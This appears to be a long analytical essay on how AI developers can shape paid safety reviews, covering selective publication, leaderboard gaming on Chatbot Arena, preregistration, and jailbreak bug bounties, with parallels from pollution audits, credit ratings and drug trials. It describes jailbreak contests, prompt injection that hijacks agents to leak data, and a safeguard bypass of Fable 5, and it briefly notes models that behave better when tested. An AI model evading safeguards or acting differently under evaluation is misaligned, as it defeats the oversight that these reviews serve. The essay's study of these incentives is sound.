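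Readers can't tell that a developer is hiding a bad score unless they know it commissioned a review. Suppose only half the developers commission one, outsiders can't tell which half, and scores in both halves would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. A developer with a bad score can then pass for one that was never reviewed. The worst 41% of reviewed developers stay silent, because readers assume that silent developers would score 41 on average. If 90% of developers commission reviews, the worst 24% of those reviewed can still hide their scores.

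Publishing one report doesn't solve the problem, since the developer may have withheld others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and each reviewer independently gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Half of developers commission one review and half commission two, and they all publish only favourable verdicts. A reader who sees a single favourable verdict should put the chance that the model is safe at 68%. If the developer commissioned only one review, the chance is actually 80%. If it commissioned two and hid the unfavourable one, the chance is 50%. The reader's estimate averages over these two cases, so it is too low in the first and too high in the second. A hospital that requires at least a 60% chance of safety would accept the model in either case, but in the second it would have rejected the model had it seen both verdicts.

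Sangiorgi and Spatt find essentially this in their model, where two honest agencies rate a project and investors understand how companies choose which ratings to publish. Investors pay a fair price on average, but companies can sell some projects for more than the hidden ratings would justify. Companies also end up worse off, because they can't commit to not shopping for ratings and so buy some they don't need. Higher fees would deter them, but a second review of an AI model costs little compared with the release.

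The model's remedy is to disclose which agencies the company has approached. A reader who knows about two reviews and sees only one can assume that the other was unfavourable, so the developer gains nothing by hiding it. This works without the developer publishing anything confidential. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a similar rule for credit ratings in 2009 but did not adopt it.

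Even readers who assume the worst when nothing is published can learn very little if the certifier decides what goes in a certificate. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Suppose buyers who knew how safe each model was would value it at between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely, and that they treat a model without a certificate as worthless. If every model can get a certificate, buyers will value a certified model at $50 million, the average value, and the certifier can charge each developer nearly that much. If the certifier revealed each model's true value, the developers of poor models wouldn't pay that much.

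Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, according to Lizzeri. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five certifying organisations, which leaves room for some competition. But if every certificate brings the same legal protection, developers have less reason to pay for an informative one.

### Twenty-seven private attempts

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard judged by ordinary users. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, and found that the operator, LMArena, let developers test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the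 one they preferred.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Counting a separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and disclosed this.

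To measure the advantage of testing several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10.

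LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, a value the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer testing 50 variants gains about 11 points once there are 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024. It also says that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain.

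LMArena is right about the identical copies, but a developer that picks the best of many scores still benefits from chance. The margins of error on those two scores were about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error, which is why LMArena's estimate is lower. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how large the advantage is on the real leaderboard, but the advantage exists and is largest when a score is new and attracts the most attention.

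LMArena also argues that a large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is a fair defence if the developer releases the model that won. Meta had labelled the version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second as experimental, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed it was the public release, which lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

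The operator, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version in force in October 2026, treats the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

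Singh and colleagues had wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on how many variants a developer could test, such as three at a time. The 2026 rules still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Fresh votes correct for luck, but readers still can't tell how many variants a developer tried.

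Developers can apply the same correction to expert reviews. A developer could use several private reviews to choose which model to release, then commission a new review of the chosen model and publish it whatever its findings.

Without new evidence, a reader can still ask how many hidden attempts it would take to explain a result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, do this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on standard tests. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to rule out chance even if no developer had hidden any variants. Under their illustrative assumptions, the top model's lead would survive between 13 and 17 hidden variants. It would survive 27 only if the variants were very similar, since nearly identical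 variants give a developer little to choose from.

Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 60 and the developer publishes a review that gives it 80. A single reviewer whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points would score it 80 or higher about 2% of the time. The highest of three such reviewers' scores would reach 80 about 7% of the time, and the highest of ten about 21%. If a reader can't rule out that the developer withheld nine other reviews, the 80 is weak evidence that the model deserves more than 60.

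### Control without hidden reports

A developer that publishes every report can still shape the findings by choosing the questions. It might ask a reviewer whether a model can design a new virus, but not whether the model can help someone grow a known one. Even if the reviewer answers honestly, many readers will take the answer as a verdict on biological risk in general.

The developer can also choose how long reviewers have. Suppose an outside team needs 20 days on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed on any day. It has about a 22% chance of finding one in 5 days and a 78% chance in 30. If the developer allows only 5 days, it can usually report truthfully that experts tried to get past the safeguards and failed.

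The choice of model version matters in the same way, as the Llama 4 case shows. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report tests of AI systems, asks whether anyone ran a test on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the reported results come from a version other than the released one. A developer might also change a model after its review, which would make an accurate report out of date.

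Choosing mild reviewers is the hardest form of control to detect. Chance errors average out over many reviews, but a reviewer who sincerely worries less than her colleagues will score the next model generously too. A developer that knows this can hire only her and publish everything she writes. The count of reviews is then accurate, no review is missing that might make readers suspicious, and a second review by the same person doesn't correct for her mildness.

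Reviewers can be lenient without knowing it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, published in ICLR Blogposts, describes a simulation of two companies that sell training data to AI developers and also evaluate the resulting models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the companies' experts. Each answered 10,000 prompts, and the experimenters trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' answers to 805 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39% of the time. The difference amounted to 44 points on a scale like Chatbot Arena's. Human experts may be less partial to work that resembles their own, but the simulation suggests that a developer could get a better evaluation by hiring the company that supplied its training data to do the evaluating.

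### Registering reviews in advance

Developers and reviewers could register each review before it starts. They would record the reviewers' names, the model version, the question, the time and access allowed, and a date for publishing the conclusion. They would also state what result would count as bad news. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, already asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

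A register needn't reveal secrets about unreleased models. The developer could publish a hash, a short code computed from the entry, and release the entry later. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that the developer hadn't changed the entry. Readers could count the hashes from the start to know how many reports to expect.

A registry entry can cover a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its method on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for deciding which future models would qualify, to stop people from trying model after model until one gave the result they hoped for. It then tested six models released after that date and treated only the first as the confirmatory test. A developer could likewise commit to a review of whichever version it releases.

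Registration would largely solve the problem of a developer hiring three reviewers and publishing only one report. Readers would see that three reviews were registered and could assume that the two unpublished ones were unfavorable. The developer also couldn't change the question, the deadline or the criteria for an unfavorable finding after seeing the results.

This depends on the register being accurate and complete. For leaderboards, Yang and Chen note that declaring the number of candidates doesn't by itself prove that the developer fixed the set before seeing any benchmark results. A developer could also leave some reviews out of a register. If reviewers refused unregistered work, a developer could hide a review only with the reviewer's cooperation. But the developer could still sound out several experts informally and register only those who seem lenient. Companies that shop for credit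 ratings can do much the same with "indicative" ratings, the preliminary opinions agencies give before a company decides whether to hire them.

It is harder to decide whether developers should also have to register private critiques. If they must, readers may treat a developer's silence about the findings as bad news, and the developer may stop asking for harsh criticism. If private critiques are exempt, a developer can commission ten, find out which reviewers are mild, and hire those reviewers for the public assessment. A compromise would be to register private critiques without publishing their findings, and to bar anyone who wrote one from publicly assessing the same model. In a field with a few dozen experts, this restriction might leave nobody to do the public assessment.

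Registration also doesn't fix a question that was too narrow from the start or a review that was planned to be too short. A developer could still choose the same mild reviewer for every model, though after several releases anyone reading the register could see the pattern.

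## Paying for each flaw found

If anyone can take part and only people who find flaws get paid, a developer gains little by favouring lenient reviewers. Software companies have long paid for criticism this way through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who report security flaws. Bounties are the closest thing to a working market for blunt criticism, and AI developers now use them for some safety problems as well as ordinary bugs.

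### How a bounty works

The developer first publishes a scope, which sets out what people may attack and which faults will earn money. A researcher who finds a fault submits it with enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The developer, or a company running the bounty, then checks that the fault is real, grades its severity and pays accordingly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, covered the model only in the Codex Desktop application. The program offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions in a new chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

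If the virologist finds such a prompt and keeps quiet, she loses the $25,000 bounty, whereas on a flat fee she would lose nothing. Her silence may not help the developer much either. If 50 other people are looking and each independently has a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. A developer that wanted to hide the flaw would have to pay everyone who found it to keep quiet. The virologist also doesn't have to guess what her colleagues will say, as she would under peer prediction, because whether the prompt works doesn't depend on what they report.

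A bounty hunter has the opposite bias, since she gains by claiming a flaw that isn't there. This does less harm than flattery as long as claims are easy to check. It is much easier to pay for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety, because one working prompt proves that a jailbreak exists but no single test can rule one out. However, Apollo Research refuses pay that depends on results, which would rule out a bounty.

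### What AI developers pay

Rewards have risen quickly. OpenAI began by paying $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. By November 2026 it was offering up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Some of the bonuses are for well-prepared reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug. OpenAI also has a five-tier loyalty scheme. Unlike a hired reviewer who hopes for repeat work, a bounty hunter who wants the loyalty bonus has to keep reporting flaws.

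These payments are for conventional security flaws, whereas the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers misuse that wouldn't count as a security vulnerability, such as text on a web page that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. SecurityWeek reports that the maximum reward is $7,500. Typical payments are far lower. In the scheme's first few days, DIGIT counted two safety rewards averaging $500. By then, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 bugs, and its payments over the previous three months averaged about $591.

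The public scheme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private schemes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a continuing programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons to restrict who can try to extract advice about pathogens, but OpenAI again decides who may take part, and the agreement probably limits what participants can say if they disagree with OpenAI's verdict.

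Anthropic has also tested safeguards before release. It first offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and later raised the maximum to $25,000 for an updated system. It also ran a challenge with eight levels, each requiring a successful jailbreak. It offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

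Anthropic therefore paid less than 19 cents per chat, and nearly everyone who took part earned nothing. An expert who needs a reliable income may prefer a contract, so a bounty attracts people who can afford to go unpaid or who enjoy the work. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many people already hunt for such flaws and share them online for entertainment. A reward gives them a reason to report the flaws to the developer.

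Contests can also cover several companies at once. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If the same people attack every model for similar rewards, readers can compare the models, which is hard with separate bounties.

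### Paying critics of research

A jailbreak is unusually easy to demonstrate. Faults in an argument or a statistical analysis usually take more judgement to confirm, but several research groups have tried paying people to find those too.

ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, pays specialists to look for mistakes in published scientific papers. A reviewer receives a fee and a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the mistakes she finds. The fee matters because a careful reviewer who finds nothing has still produced useful evidence, and a pure bounty would pay her nothing for it. But ERROR needs a paper's authors to cooperate, and pays them as well. Authors who suspect that their work has serious mistakes can decline to take part, much as a developer can decline to open a bounty.

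In 2020 the psychologists Daniël Lakens, Nicholas Coles and colleagues recruited a paid "red team" to look for problems in a study before publication. An arbiter decided which of the reported problems were critical, and each critical problem earned a donation to charity. The researchers being reviewed therefore could not save face by calling a serious problem trivial, and the critics could not earn more by exaggerating. Giving the bonus to charity presumably also gives critics less reason to search hard, although pride may make up for some of that.

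GiveWell, which recommends charities, took a looser approach in its 2022 Change Our Mind contest. It offered prizes for the best criticism of its estimates of how much good each donation does. One of the winners, Noah Haber, criticised how GiveWell handled uncertainty. A bounty that requires a working demonstration would not have paid for that argument. But GiveWell judged the entries itself, so the contest depended on its willingness to reward unwelcome criticism. A contest also rewards the best entries submitted, so a prize reflects how an entry compared with the others more than how serious the fault was.

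AI developers could borrow from all three. A safety argument of the kind METR reviews for Anthropic is more like a scientific paper than software. A developer could pay a few reviewers a fee to read the argument, add a bonus for each serious gap they find, and let an arbiter it doesn't employ decide what counts as serious.

### When bad reports are cheap to write

If researchers lose nothing when a report is rejected, they have a reason to submit doubtful ones. Writing a plausible report used to take enough work to discourage this, but language models can now produce one in seconds. After a stream of worthless AI-written reports, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced in January 2026 that they would end their bug bounty.

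Google had the same problem despite its far larger staff. It stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google describes the pause as temporary. It had warned in March about hallucinated bugs and trivial issues (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*), though it spent much of the same year praising AI for finding real bugs. The tools that help skilled people find flaws also lead unskilled people to think they have found flaws that don't exist.

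Spamming a developer with reports can be profitable even if nearly all of them are false. If a successful report earns $591, OpenAI's recent average, and a false one costs $1 to generate, submitting any report with more than about a 1 in 590 chance of success is profitable. If the developer's engineers spend an hour on each report, they could then spend about 590 hours for every real flaw.

A refundable deposit would help. If a researcher puts down $20 and gets it back only when her report is valid, she needs about a 3.4% chance of success (one valid report in 29) to break even. But a deposit would also discourage honest beginners. Lost deposits should go to charity, as in Knuteson's scheme.

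Developers more often shift some of the checking to the researcher. Under its security bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. This rule works better for software bugs than for biological jailbreaks, because a developer can quickly confirm that a model answered a question but may need a virologist to judge whether the answer would work.

### Who decides how serious a fault is

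Even when everyone agrees that a fault exists, the payment depends on how severe it is rated, and the developer usually decides the rating. OpenAI decides on safety rewards and their size at its own discretion, SecurityWeek reports. A developer that rates faults as less severe than they are saves money and can say its model has had no serious failures. Researchers who feel cheated may stop submitting reports, which gives the developer some reason to rate fairly.

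A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much grades for the same flaw can differ. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaw as minor. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July.

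Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though outsiders can check part of it by giving other companies' models the same task. Government testers also agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But a fault Anthropic considered minor had kept its best public model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic noted that the industry had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is.

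With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has since begun drafting one. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

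That last rule limits a developer's ability to play down a fault, but somebody still has to assign the four scores. A zero on the first ends the process at level 0, whatever the other three would have been. Graders also compare the jailbreak with the tools available on the day they assess it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The comparison is sensible, but a grader who waits for other models to catch up can turn a serious fault into a trivial one. If the grade determined a reward, the contract would need to require a comparison with the tools available on the date of submission.

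Developers sometimes have good grounds to reject a claim. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's supposed bypass of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. An outsider can't easily tell such a rejection from an unfair one without seeing the evidence, but publishing the evidence might be dangerous. An independent arbiter, like the one in the red-team study, could review it privately.

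A critic of a company can earn money on the stock market without the company judging her work. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, publishes what she has found and hopes to buy the shares back for less. If she borrows and sells 10,000 shares at $50 and the price falls to $40, she makes $100,000 before costs. In 2020 Hindenburg Research, which had bet against the truck maker Nikola, accused the company of deceiving investors about its technology. A jury convicted Nikola's founder of fraud in 2022, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

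A short seller doesn't need the company to invite her or grade her findings favourably, and she loses money if investors ignore them. But she can also profit from a false alarm if she buys the shares back before anyone refutes it. Short selling also requires a company with tradable shares, and the price responds only to harm that investors expect to lose money from. A flaw that would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales might move the price more than one that could kill strangers, if the company would not be liable for the deaths.

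### Faults that earn nothing

Most bounties pay only for faults that a researcher can reliably reproduce. OpenAI's safety bounty program, for example, pays for a way to take over an AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten earns nothing. A criminal who tried that attack on 100 people could expect to take over ten of their agents.

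Other faults can't be demonstrated. The unclear capability criteria that METR raised in its gpt-oss-120b review may have mattered more than many bugs, but there was no attack to show. OpenAI's safety bounty can reward faults outside its listed categories, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A weak argument for releasing a model, or a suspicion that the model behaves better when it detects a test, would rarely meet those conditions.

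### What an unclaimed bounty shows

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic ran an external bounty before Fable 5's release in which participants spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how long a skilled person would need to find one if it existed.

Suppose a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that the safeguards have a universal jailbreak and that they have none. If there is one, it takes m hours of work to find on average, and a searcher is equally likely to succeed in any hour. The chance of missing it for T hours is then e^(−T/m). By Bayes' rule, after T hours without success the reader should put the probability of a jailbreak at

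1 / (1 + e^(T/m))

| Hours of search without success | If a jailbreak takes 500 hours to find | If it takes 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 45% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 12% |

Spending a thousand hours searching without finding a jailbreak is therefore good evidence that there isn't one that takes 500 hours to find, but almost no evidence that there isn't one that takes 5,000. After release, 100 attackers who each spent 100 hours searching would have an 86% chance between them of finding the harder one.

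Anthropic at least disclosed how many hours participants spent. If a developer says only that nobody claimed its bounty, readers don't know whether experts searched for months or nobody tried. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists, and that finding one would take 500 hours on average. If she considers 20 hours and 1,000 hours of searching equally likely, the unclaimed bounty should lower her estimate only to 35%. To interpret the result, she would need to know the hours spent, how skilled the participants were, and how much access they had.

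A small reward makes it more likely that nobody seriously looked for flaws. Suppose a serious attempt takes $2,000 worth of the virologist's time. With a $25,000 reward, she needs an 8% chance of winning to make it worthwhile, and with $50,000 she needs 4%. If better safeguards cut her chance to 1%, the reward would have to be $200,000. A developer that improves its safeguards without raising the reward will therefore have fewer people testing them. It could pay testers for their hours, as ERROR does, and add a bonus for success.

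The number of successful claims is also hard to interpret. The 417 bugs that OpenAI had paid for may reflect careless programming or a large number of people looking for bugs.

A bounty is best suited to a narrow question, such as whether anyone can find a prompt that gets all five answers out of GPT-5.5. A successful claim answers the question, and a long, well-documented effort that fails is some evidence that such a prompt is hard to find. Neither result shows how safe the system is overall. No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known when Anthropic restored access, but a narrow jailbreak had led to the export controls, and the bounty's result didn't rule out narrow jailbreaks. A developer that wants to know the total risk has to ask someone for a forecast, which again means paying for an estimate that it may prefer to be low.

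## What happened in other industries where the assessed party pays

Factories, bond issuers and drug companies have long paid for assessments of their own conduct or products, and researchers have measured how much the payment distorts the results. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where economists changed the auditors' incentives at randomly chosen plants and then checked the auditors' readings.

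### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements to save money.

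Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

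1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

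Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

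| Share of readings | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

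Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of this came from water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

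The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions in pollution. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

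The trial cannot show which of the four changes made the auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have worked alone. With only a higher fee, an auditor could keep the extra money without taking more measurements. Back-checks alone would leave plants free to hire lenient auditors, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the work.

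Two further findings are suggestive. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of that pay, so something else might have changed at the start of that year. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants outside the new system if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients in that group.

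The trial is therefore strong evidence for the package but much weaker evidence for paying for accuracy by itself. The most accurate auditors earned only 50% more than the least accurate. This modest reward did not have to outweigh the prospect of being rehired by the plant, because random assignment had already removed most of what auditors could gain that way.

Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random and the price is fixed, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that several of the economists belong to. The state also requires back-checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could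 shrink if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

An AI developer could copy much of this system for tests that produce a score. Back-checks would be easier in one respect, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, whereas a developer can give a second laboratory the same version of a model. But tests of AI models are less standardised than the pollution tests, in which the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods. If two honest laboratories disagreed on whether successes through loopholes count, as they could have with GPT-5.4, it would look as if one of them had lied.

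The number of participants matters too. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so an auditor who upset one plant had many others to work for. If only three organisations can assess some danger for five developers, even random assignment will soon pair the same parties again. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and an accurate report on an AI model will likewise change the developer's behaviour only if somebody is prepared to act on it.

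### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate on a bond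 by about 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because Moody's ratings serve as the benchmark, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, while a new rating method would probably have affected other bonds as well. But the evidence comes from a single agency that switched once, at a time it chose, so it is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

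Studies disagree on whether agencies paid by investors give better ratings. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency whose subscribers pay. Moody's was slower to recognise that a company might default, and Rapid Ratings ranked companies more accurately by risk. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found no consistent advantage. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and its accuracy was similar or worse. Agencies also differ in their staff and methods, so these comparisons cannot fully isolate the effect of who pays. The 1974 switch is more informative because it shows what happened when the same agency changed its source of income.

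Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a bond's owner benefits from a high rating and someone betting against the bond benefits from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) recounts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones in January 2013 for false statements in its application for official recognition. The agency had said it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions in particular securities, but its staff knew this about some clients. An insurer or investor that paid for a review of an AI model might also prefer a particular result.

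An agency paid by investors may still be useful as a rival. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones began rating the same company. A rival can have this effect without being the more accurate of the two, but it needs enough information to form its own opinion. An outsider can learn much more about a company from its published accounts than about an AI model that the developer has not yet released.

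Researchers can judge rating agencies because the agencies rate thousands of bonds, some of which default every year. Nobody will have a comparable record for forecasts of AI catastrophes, so a similar drift in AI assessments could go unnoticed for much longer. The pressure on reviewers may also be greater. A big rating agency has so many clients that losing one usually matters little, whereas an evaluator with four equally large developers as clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's and found a wider gap when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

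### Company-sponsored medical research

Drug companies pay for many of the studies that doctors use to decide whether a drug works. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Its searches ended in 2015, and it was still the version on Cochrane's website in August 2026.

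The review reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
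| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products work, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have made favourable results either more or less common.

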